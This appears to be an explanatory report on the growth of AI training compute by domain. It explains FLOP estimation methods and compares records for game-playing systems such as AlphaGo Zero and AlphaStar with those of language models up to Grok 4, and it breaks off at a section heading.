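# Training compute growth by application domain, from games to language and biology

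## How training compute is measured and how models are assigned to domains

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Most modern AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that series are the model's parameters, and training changes them gradually, over many examples, to improve the outputs. Researchers track training compute because it lets them compare models that otherwise have little in common, and because performance tends to rise with it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that language models' error fell along a smooth, predictable curve as training compute increased more than a millionfold.

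Training compute has grown unevenly across application domains. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, estimates that AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and that Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Compute grew fastest at first for game-playing systems, which held the record at the end of 2019. Language models passed them in 2020 and their compute kept growing, while compute for speech, weather and image recognition models levelled off far below. All these comparisons depend on someone's judgment about which domain each model belongs to. They also depend on estimates, because many developers don't publish their training compute.

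### FLOP and rates of growth

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip makers describe their hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a speed rather than an amount of work. Some papers give training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

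Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. Some software counts the pair as one, so misreading a paper can halve the total. Epoch AI also does not adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips process 16-bit numbers faster. Part of the historical rise in FLOP therefore came from developers switching to lower-precision numbers on the same hardware.

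An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Grok 4 stands nine orders of magnitude above AlexNet. Researchers state growth as a multiple per year, as orders of magnitude per year or as a doubling time, and converting between them takes only logarithms. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then:

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g

Epoch AI's headline figure is that training compute for notable models has grown 4.4 times per year since 2010, which is 0.64 orders of magnitude per year, or a doubling every 5.6 months. Its accompanying regression gives 4.7 times per year, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3 to 5.2. Over a decade, the difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of about two. Rounding the slope can also matter, since 0.6 orders of magnitude per year means a fourfold annual rise and 0.7 means a fivefold one.

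### Two ways to estimate a training run

When a developer does not report training compute, outsiders can work from the hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30 to 50%.

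Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI reported that one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, a V100-day being one Nvidia V100 chip running for one day. OpenAI did not state the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

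The utilisation is a guess, but a different value would not change the result much. At 50%, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²². A missing number format can cause a larger error. The paper on MedBERT, a medical model, reports a week of training on one V100 but doesn't give the number format, and Epoch AI estimates that this alone could change the result by a factor of four.

The second method counts operations, and for text models it comes down to one short formula. A text model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Consider what a single parameter costs for a single token. In the forward pass, when the network turns its input into a prediction, the parameter multiplies one number and the network adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the parameters so as to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating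 training compute of deep learning models* breaks this pass into two calculations for each layer of the network: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the program needs in order to carry on to the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP and the total comes to 6. The final adjustment of the parameters costs little, because developers usually make it once for a large batch of examples. Hence:

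training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula for training compute that researchers often call the 6ND rule, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples. The examples here are tokens, and each token is counted again every time the model trains on it.

The rule is an approximation with known exceptions. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the network, N should include only the parameters active for that token. Convolutional image recognition networks apply the same few parameters at many positions in a picture, so an estimator has to count connections instead of parameters. Embedding tables, where a text model looks up a list of numbers for each token, contain parameters but require almost no arithmetic. For example, the original Transformer, a 2017 translation model from Google, had 213 million parameters, about 62 million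 of them in embeddings, and trained on 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with the embeddings and 6.8 × 10¹⁸ without them, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸.

Kaplan and colleagues, who used the rule in their scaling study, also left out the computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. By their formula, this adds a fraction equal to the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers the network carries for each token. For a width of 8,192, the omitted part is about 4% of the rule's total with texts of 4,096 tokens, but it would exceed that total with texts of 131,072 tokens.

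For some models, both methods are possible and their estimates can be compared. Meta's Llama 2-70B, a language model from 2023, used 1.72 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Records* combines this with the chip's peak speed and a utilisation of 40% to estimate 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% more. Estimates agree this closely only when the model is well documented. Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it can use either method, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. The European Commission (2025) also describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act.

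Neither method works when a company discloses almost nothing. Epoch AI may then infer a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method assumes that the model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as those models do, so the resulting estimate cannot be used as evidence of the model's efficiency.

### Stages of training and base models

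Most large models go through several stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a large, general dataset, which a text model does by predicting the next token. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset for a narrower purpose. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions or answers and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to refine language models and to train game-playing systems from scratch.

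Training compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning because the model learns from attempts it has to generate first. A total based on chip-hours may include the compute used to generate them, while a total based only on parameter updates leaves it out. The choice matters most for games, where systems generate enormous amounts of data through self-play, playing against copies of themselves. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

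Epoch AI includes the training compute of the base model, the model that was fine-tuned, in a fine-tuned model's total. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Flan-PaLM, which Google made by fine-tuning PaLM, has the same total to two digits because the fine-tuning took so little compute by comparison. This rule is useful for measuring how much compute a model's abilities depend on, but less helpful for measuring how much a robotics or biology laboratory used, since a team can inherit a very large total by fine-tuning a model that someone else trained.

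Compute for the base model and for fine-tuning often can't be separated. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database, 709 have an entry for the base model and only 260 have one for fine-tuning compute. The rule of including the base model's compute also has exceptions. VILA-13B, an image-and-text model from Nvidia and MIT, contains the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but its figure is 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The smaller Llama 2-7B is listed at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, so the VILA figure can't include the base model.

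The count excludes failed runs, small experiments and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. These are shares of spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP may be higher. Even so, a model's training compute is probably a small part of the compute used to develop it.

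### Epoch AI's database and its domain labels

Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models (38%) have a training compute figure. For trends, Epoch AI mostly uses the 1,128 notable models. A model is notable if it meets at least one criterion in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, such as more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a training cost above a million dollars (a threshold that rises with the most expensive model to date), historical significance, or the best result of its time on a recognised task. Many small models qualify under the last criterion. Training compute for notable language models from 2018 ranged from about 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a domain's average can be a poor guide to its largest models.

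Frontier models are the few that had the most training compute when they were released. Epoch AI counts the top five in *Records* but the top ten on the database's front page.

Each figure has a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is Speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. At a growth rate of 4.4 times per year, compute takes about nine months to grow by a factor of 3 and more than two years to grow by a factor of 30. Two Speculative figures that differ by a factor of 3 might easily be in the wrong order, while two Likely figures that differ by a factor of 100 are almost certainly in the right order if their errors are independent.

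The domain label is a broad field of application, such as language, vision, games or biology, and a separate task label records finer detail. One model may have several domains. Epoch AI lists Galactica, a Meta model for scientific text, under both language and biology. It lists GPT-4 under multimodal, language and vision, so a single large language model can also set the record for vision. The boundaries between domains are not always consistent. OpenAI's ADM and an earlier system from Berkeley generate pictures by the same general technique, but ADM is classed as image generation and the Berkeley system as vision.

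Coverage varies considerably by domain. In June 2026 the database held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, and Epoch AI warns that more specialised fields probably have worse coverage. Its table of notable models with known compute, which runs to September 2025, has seven entries under earth science and one under recommendation.

With numbers this small, a fitted growth rate may mean very little. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, fitted separate trends to the domains for 2009 to 2022:

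| Domain | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval for growth (orders of magnitude per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 | 0.0 to 1.1 |

Games have the shortest doubling time in the table, but the interval for their growth rate runs from no growth to more than a tenfold increase each year. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend in games. They suggested that the data might be too sparse, or that different games might be separate domains.

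Tracking only record models, those with more training compute than any earlier model in their domain, keeps small models from lowering the average. But Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record models because a few extreme projects can dominate the result. Including just two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, noticeably slowed the apparent growth after 2015 in their data. In a domain with only a few known models, the individual records and their dates are therefore better evidence than any single growth rate.

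## Game-playing systems from DQN to AlphaStar and after

Games gave reinforcement learning researchers an almost unlimited supply of data, because a computer can play millions of them without human help and the rules determine who won. Developers could therefore turn extra computing power directly into training data. This made some training runs very large and made it hard to say what to count in their total compute.

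Epoch AI estimates that DQN, a DeepMind system that learned Atari video games in 2013, took 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to train. Its estimate for AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, is 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute therefore rose 39-million-fold in just under six years, or about 20-fold per year. The table lists every games model that set a training compute record by Epoch AI's current figures, plus OpenAI Five, which came close to AlphaStar.

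| System | Game | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Atari games | December 2013 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| SmooCT | Poker | July 2014 | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| AlphaGo Fan | Go | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Lee | Go | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² |

The rate of 20 times per year depends heavily on starting with DQN, which was a small experiment even for its time. AlexNet had used about 170 times as much compute the year before. Record compute for games rose about 140,000-fold in the 21 months between DQN and AlphaGo Fan, catching up with other fields. From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaStar it rose about 290-fold in four years, or fourfold per year, slightly slower than the trend for notable models as a whole.

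### DQN and the first AlphaGo systems

DQN, short for deep Q-network, learned from screen images. Its network estimated how many points each possible action would eventually bring. The program stored the results of its actions and used random batches of them to adjust the network so that its estimates fitted the scores better.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis of compute trends, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, estimates the compute used to train DQN. One forward pass takes about 2.5 million multiply-adds. OpenAI multiplied this by 5 million updates, 32 examples per update, two FLOP per multiply-add, and three to cover the forward and backward passes. The result is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure.

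This count covers only the compute used for gradient updates to the network's parameters and excludes the compute used to play the games. If DQN chose one action per update, playing added only about 1%, because choosing an action took one forward pass through the network and each update took the equivalent of 96.

Go needed a different approach, because a player has to look ahead through an enormous number of possible continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how DeepMind trained the successive versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui, had two networks. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The value network learned to predict the winner of games the policy network played against itself.

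During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations one at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that look promising or that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates that position and updates its statistics for every move along the way. After many simulations, the program plays a move that the search has visited often.

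AlphaGo Lee, which beat the former world champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had larger networks and trained for longer. DeepMind also trained its value network on fast games that the full AlphaGo program played against itself, rather than on games between policy networks alone, and repeated the procedure several times. This was an early step towards putting the search inside the training loop, where it would later take by far the largest share of the compute.

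### Counting AlphaGo Zero's self-play

AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) learned without any human games. It started by playing random moves, and its single network predicted a probability for each move and the winner of the game. For every move of every training game, the program ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's preferred moves and the game's winner. Since the search usually found better moves than the network alone, the network improved by imitating it, and the improved network made the next round of searches stronger.

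After three days of training, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind trained a larger version, the one used in most compute comparisons, for about 40 days. Silver and colleagues report that this run used 29 million games of self-play and 3.1 million updates on batches of 2,048 positions each. The compute used for self-play and for updating the network can both be estimated from these numbers.

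The calculation begins with one forward pass. The network consists almost entirely of convolutional layers, which apply a small filter at every point of the 19 × 19 board. Each filter covers 3 × 3 points, and the layer turns 256 numbers per point into another 256. One layer therefore costs:

19 × 19 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 2 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP

The network has 40 blocks of two such layers, so a forward pass costs about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. (In their methods section, Silver and colleagues describe 39 blocks and an initial layer, which would lower the result by about 2%.) Each update needs a forward and a backward pass, together worth three forward passes, for every position in the batch:

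parameter updates = 3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

For self-play, each simulation evaluates roughly one new position and so costs one forward pass. The number of moves per game has to be an assumption, and 200 is a reasonable one for Go:

self-play = 29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into generating good training examples through self-play, which used almost 500 times as much compute as the updates. The program ran 1,600 forward passes to choose each move, then trained on the equivalent of about one position for each one it had generated. Training on a position took as much compute as three forward passes.

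Several details would change the self-play figure, though not its order of magnitude. AlphaGo Zero saved forward passes by keeping part of the search tree from one move to the next and, in the large run, by storing evaluations of positions it could reach by different routes. It also resigned most of the games it was clearly losing, which shortened them. However, DeepMind also tested a new version of the network every 1,000 updates in a 400-game match, which adds about 1.2 million games, or 4%.

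The hardware suggests a similar total. A search of 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, and in matches AlphaGo Zero ran on a machine with four of Google's TPUs, chips built for neural networks. If the self-play machines were the same, each performed about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 37% of the peak speed of four first-generation TPUs, which is a typical utilisation. In *Zero performance*, a discussion on a Go programmers' mailing list, a participant likewise concluded that self-play used most of the compute, with an estimated 1,500 or more TPUs generating games and only 64 graphics processors (GPUs) updating the network.

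Published estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of several hundred. OpenAI put it at 300,000 times AlexNet's, which implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and other early estimates were between 2 and 3 × 10²³. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), Epoch AI's survey of the largest models, also placed AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master above 10²³. Epoch AI's table now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master.

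The new figure for AlphaGo Zero matches the reconstructed compute for the parameter updates to two digits. It therefore probably leaves out self-play, although Epoch AI has not confirmed this. The omission would be easy to make because Epoch AI's general rule for counting operations works for a model that learns from existing data but leaves out the compute used to generate the examples.

Compute estimates for AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess and shogi as well as Go, show a similar gap. Epoch AI lists it at 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives about 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero's main Go run. Even if each chip averaged only 10¹³ operations per second, roughly a tenth of a first-generation TPU's peak, the total would be 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than a hundred times Epoch AI's figure.

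If training compute means all the FLOP spent on training, the total for AlphaGo Zero should include self-play. Gradient-update compute alone is a poor measure of what it took to build the system, because DeepMind had to pay for the self-play and could not have trained the network without it. Counting only the updates is still useful for comparing how much learning took place in AlphaGo Zero and in a language model. A language model learns from text that people have already written, and nobody includes the work of writing it in the model's training compute.

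If self-play is counted, AlphaGo Zero becomes the record game-playing system at 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as Epoch AI's figure for the 2020 language model GPT-3. AlphaStar then falls short of the record, and growth in training compute for games stopped in 2017 instead of 2019. If self-play is excluded, AlphaGo Zero used less compute than AlphaGo Lee, which it beat 100–0. It also stops being an outlier, which matters for the trend fits by Sevilla and colleagues because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had distorted their estimate of growth after 2015.

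### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are harder to search than Go because players see only part of the map, act in real time and make thousands of decisions in a game. OpenAI and DeepMind both trained systems that choose an action directly from the network's output, without a tree search. Playing a move therefore took much less compute relative to learning from it, and total training compute grew for other reasons.

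OpenAI Five controlled a team of five characters in Dota 2. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes it as a scaled-up use of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the network in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. OpenAI handcrafted the rewards, simplified some of the game's rules and allowed only some of the characters. OpenAI Five beat a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents. These wins came before DeepMind published AlphaStar, but Epoch AI dates OpenAI Five by its paper, which came out after AlphaStar's.

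Epoch AI separately lists OpenAI Five Rerun, a version that OpenAI trained from scratch. It took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of the original's 6.7 × 10²². OpenAI had kept training the original through changes to the game and the network, so part of its compute went into the development process. Few developers repeat a run in this way, so most large compute totals probably can't be split into what the final system needed and what development added.

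DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, which put it above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then improved it through games against other versions of AlphaStar. The human data remained important because random exploration almost never produces the long sequence of actions that a StarCraft strategy requires. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, against 1,540 for the full method. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.

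Plain self-play can also stall in StarCraft, because strategy A can beat B and B can beat C, while C beats A. An agent that always trains against its latest version may cycle through such strategies without improving. DeepMind therefore built a league of 12 agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained against themselves and against past members of the league. The other nine were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. All 12 received the same hardware, so three-quarters of the training compute went to agents that DeepMind never intended to use as players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

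Vinyals and colleagues write that each agent trained on 32 third-generation TPUs over 44 days. The difficulty is that "TPU" can mean a chip, which has two cores, or a board, which holds four chips and eight cores. Their methods section settles it. Each agent had 16 eight-core devices for playing and a 128-core group for updating the network, 256 cores in all, which equals 32 boards. The Register (2019) read it the same way and counted 3,072 cores across the league. A board has a peak of about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At a utilisation of 33%, the total is:

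12 × 32 × 44 × 86,400 × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Treating the 32 TPUs as chips rather than boards would give a quarter of this, 5 × 10²². Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 × 10²³ lies between the two. It is consistent with 18% utilisation of all the boards or 36% utilisation of only the half that updated the network, so the parts of the system it covers can't be determined from the figure alone.

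Estimating AlphaStar's training compute by counting operations is no easier. Each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, or 2.3 × 10¹² steps for the league over 44 days. With 139 million parameters, the 6ND rule gives 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is an underestimate because AlphaStar's network applies the same parameters repeatedly, to every unit in the game and every part of the map.

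The game simulators are a smaller problem. DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at a time for each agent on the equivalent of 150 processors, or about 1,800 processors for the whole league. Even if each had performed 10¹² FLOP per second throughout training, they would have added only about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 6% of Epoch AI's total, and much of a game engine's work isn't floating-point arithmetic. The plausible range for AlphaStar therefore spans about a factor of four, far narrower than the range for AlphaGo Zero.

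Still, a factor of four is enough to change which system holds the record. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the only game-playing systems above 10²³ FLOP. By September 2025, AlphaStar was the only one above that line in Epoch AI's table, although nobody had trained a larger game-playing system in the meantime.

### Cheaper training and the end of the records

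No later game-playing system with a known compute figure has used more training compute than AlphaStar, apart from multimodal language models that can also play games. The two largest in Epoch AI's table, both from DeepMind in 2021, were meant to play a wider range of games. GOAT, an agent that learned many different games in a simulated three-dimensional world, used 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. Student of Games, a single program for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard, used 3.7 × 10²².

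One reason is that self-play became much more efficient. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street, became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on about 27 V100 GPUs. Wu calculates that KataGo used 1.4 GPU-years and ELF OpenGo used 74, about 50 times as much. Because the two differed in hardware and engineering, he also compared the number of network evaluations during self-play, weighted by network size, and again found a factor of about 50.

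KataGo's most instructive change was to vary the length of its searches. Each game gives the network only one result to learn from, so short searches help it learn to predict the winner by leaving time for more games. Learning to predict good moves requires long searches. KataGo ran a long search on a random quarter of its moves and a short one on the rest, and trained only on positions where the search had been long. At the final settings of 1,000 evaluations for long searches and 200 for short ones, the average is 400 per move, a quarter of AlphaGo Zero's number.

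Wu also had the network predict who would own each point on the board at the end of the game. If the program misjudged one corner, this told the training procedure where the error lay, while a bare loss did not. To measure each technique, he repeated the first two days of training without it and compared how long the program took to reach the same strength:

| Technique removed | Factor by which training took longer |
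|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 |
| Sharing information across the whole board | 1.60 |
| Features specific to Go | 1.55 |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forcing exploration, then removing it from the training data | 1.25 |

The factors multiply to about 9. Wu suspects that their true combined effect was larger, because some techniques became more useful as training went on, and he attributes part of the remaining gap to differences in implementation. The 50-fold reduction in compute relative to ELF OpenGo is therefore well supported, but there is weaker evidence that the new ideas alone produced it.

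Epoch AI's figure for KataGo, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, seems to have the same problem as its figure for AlphaGo Zero. At 30% utilisation, KataGo's 513 GPU-days come to 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP with 16-bit numbers and about 2 × 10²⁰ with 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit calculation gives roughly 9 × 10²² FLOP for ELF OpenGo. This makes a total above 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero more believable, since its network was twice as deep as ELF OpenGo's and it played for about three times as long.

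Greater efficiency does not by itself explain why the records ended, because developers can use the saved compute to train stronger players, as KataGo's contributors did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks had more than 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days of training, about 29 times the original run. Under the same 16-bit assumptions, this is about 5 × 10²² FLOP, more than Student of Games used. The extra compute made KataGo stronger but not reliable, since researchers could still train an opponent to exploit weaknesses in its play.

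In poker, training compute fell. Epoch AI lists Libratus, which beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017, at 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Two years later, Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker with 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 8,000 times less. Pluribus appeared less than four months before AlphaStar, which used more than a million times as much compute.

### Scaling laws and the ceiling of perfect play

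A board game with fixed rules and no hidden information has a best possible way to play. A program that has found it gains nothing from further training, whereas a language model can in principle keep improving its predictions by smaller and smaller amounts. Jones (2021) measured how much compute a program needs to learn to play perfectly in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*.

Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The rules are simple, and the difficulty depends on the board size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and had the snapshots play one another. He also matched the best snapshots against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and set MoHex's rating to zero as the top of the scale.

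On every board, strength followed the same curve. It stayed flat at first, while the program played almost at random, then rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part, the best rating for a given amount of compute was approximately:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(training compute) − 430 × board size − 4,400

Ten times more compute adds about 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. On the 9 × 9 board, the formula reaches zero, the rating for perfect play, at roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single consumer graphics card could do in about three hours. Jones found that results on small boards predicted the results on larger ones well.

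*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros showing that, as in Hex, playing strength rose predictably with network size in Connect Four and Pentago. Developers can use such scaling laws to choose the best network size for a given compute budget before training.

Perfect play was probably not the limit for the largest systems. If Jones's factor of seven continued to hold, perfect Hex on a 19 × 19 board would need about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten times the highest estimate for any specialised game-playing system. This extrapolates ten steps beyond the data, and Go is a different game, but it suggests that perfect play may be far off. AlphaStar clearly had room to improve at StarCraft too, since it played at the level of strong human players and not far beyond them.

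Developers could also make a system play better without more training by letting it search more during play. Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute can replace about a 15-fold increase in search compute, and vice versa. AlphaGo Zero's network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, but it reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

A better explanation for the halt is that developers had achieved what they wanted. Vinyals and colleagues call StarCraft a stepping stone towards agents for real-world problems, and once a program had matched or beaten the leading human players, another tenfold increase in compute would have shown little new. OpenAI had warned in 2018 that even larger runs would depend on sufficient economic incentive, and a stronger Go program offered less of that than a language model did.

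### Game agents since 2022

Most later research on specialised game agents has used modest amounts of compute. DreamerV3, a 2023 system from DeepMind and the University of Toronto, learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. It collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Epoch AI lists it at 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 500 times less than AlphaStar. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) follows KataGo in pursuing efficiency. It examines how a chess program on a limited budget should divide its compute, for instance when to stop a search and which stored positions to learn from again. In discussing related work, it cautions that the best division depends on the game, so KataGo's settings may not suit chess.

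Other recent agents start from a language model. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, builds on its Gemini models and follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. Epoch AI's table ends two months earlier and has no figure for SIMA 2, but under Epoch AI's rules the total would include the training compute of the underlying Gemini model. Among the first Gemini models, Gemini 1.0 Pro took 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which are 16 and 450 times AlphaStar's total.

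If SIMA 2's base model is of a similar size, SIMA 2 would easily exceed AlphaStar in total training compute. But Google would have used nearly all of that compute to train the general-purpose base model, before anyone trained it to play games. We would need to know how much compute SIMA 2's additional training used, including any games it played to generate data, to tell whether developers are again using more compute to teach systems to play games.

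## How language models became the largest training runs

When DeepMind published AlphaStar in October 2019, the largest language model was Google's T5-11B, which had taken less than a third as much compute to train as AlphaStar. By July 2025, the largest language model had taken about 15,000 times as much compute as T5-11B. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for some of the best-known models from this period.

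| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Google | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
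| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

GNMT, a translation system that Google built for its own products, looks out of place at the top, and its figure is partly a guess. OpenAI started from a version that trained for nine days on 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs, using about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 33% utilisation. The production version had 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied the first version's total by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. The true total could easily be three times higher or lower.

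Even so, Epoch AI lists no language model with more training compute than GNMT until Facebook's RoBERTa in July 2019. This is partly because Google's Transformer design greatly reduced the compute needed to train language models. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that the Transformer surpassed a three-year-old system at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. Developers soon used the saved compute to train larger models. Among Transformers, T5-11B used 118 times as much compute as BERT-Large had one year earlier.

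Growth then settled down. Training compute rose about 4.5-fold per year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.9-fold per year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

### When language models overtook games

The date when language models became the largest training runs depends on whether AlphaGo Zero's total includes self-play. If it doesn't, GNMT overtook the game-playing systems in September 2016, with more than three times AlphaGo Lee's compute. Games regained the lead with AlphaStar in October 2019 and held it for three months, until Meena, a chatbot, matched AlphaStar's compute. GPT-3 then used clearly more compute than even the higher estimates for AlphaStar.

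AlphaGo Zero took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, including self-play, and was the largest training run from October 2017. GPT-3 used about the same amount of compute. The first language models clearly above that level came in autumn 2021, among them Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model that took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If OpenAI's lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero, about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, is right, language models took the lead with GPT-3 in May 2020.

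### The dispute over a stall

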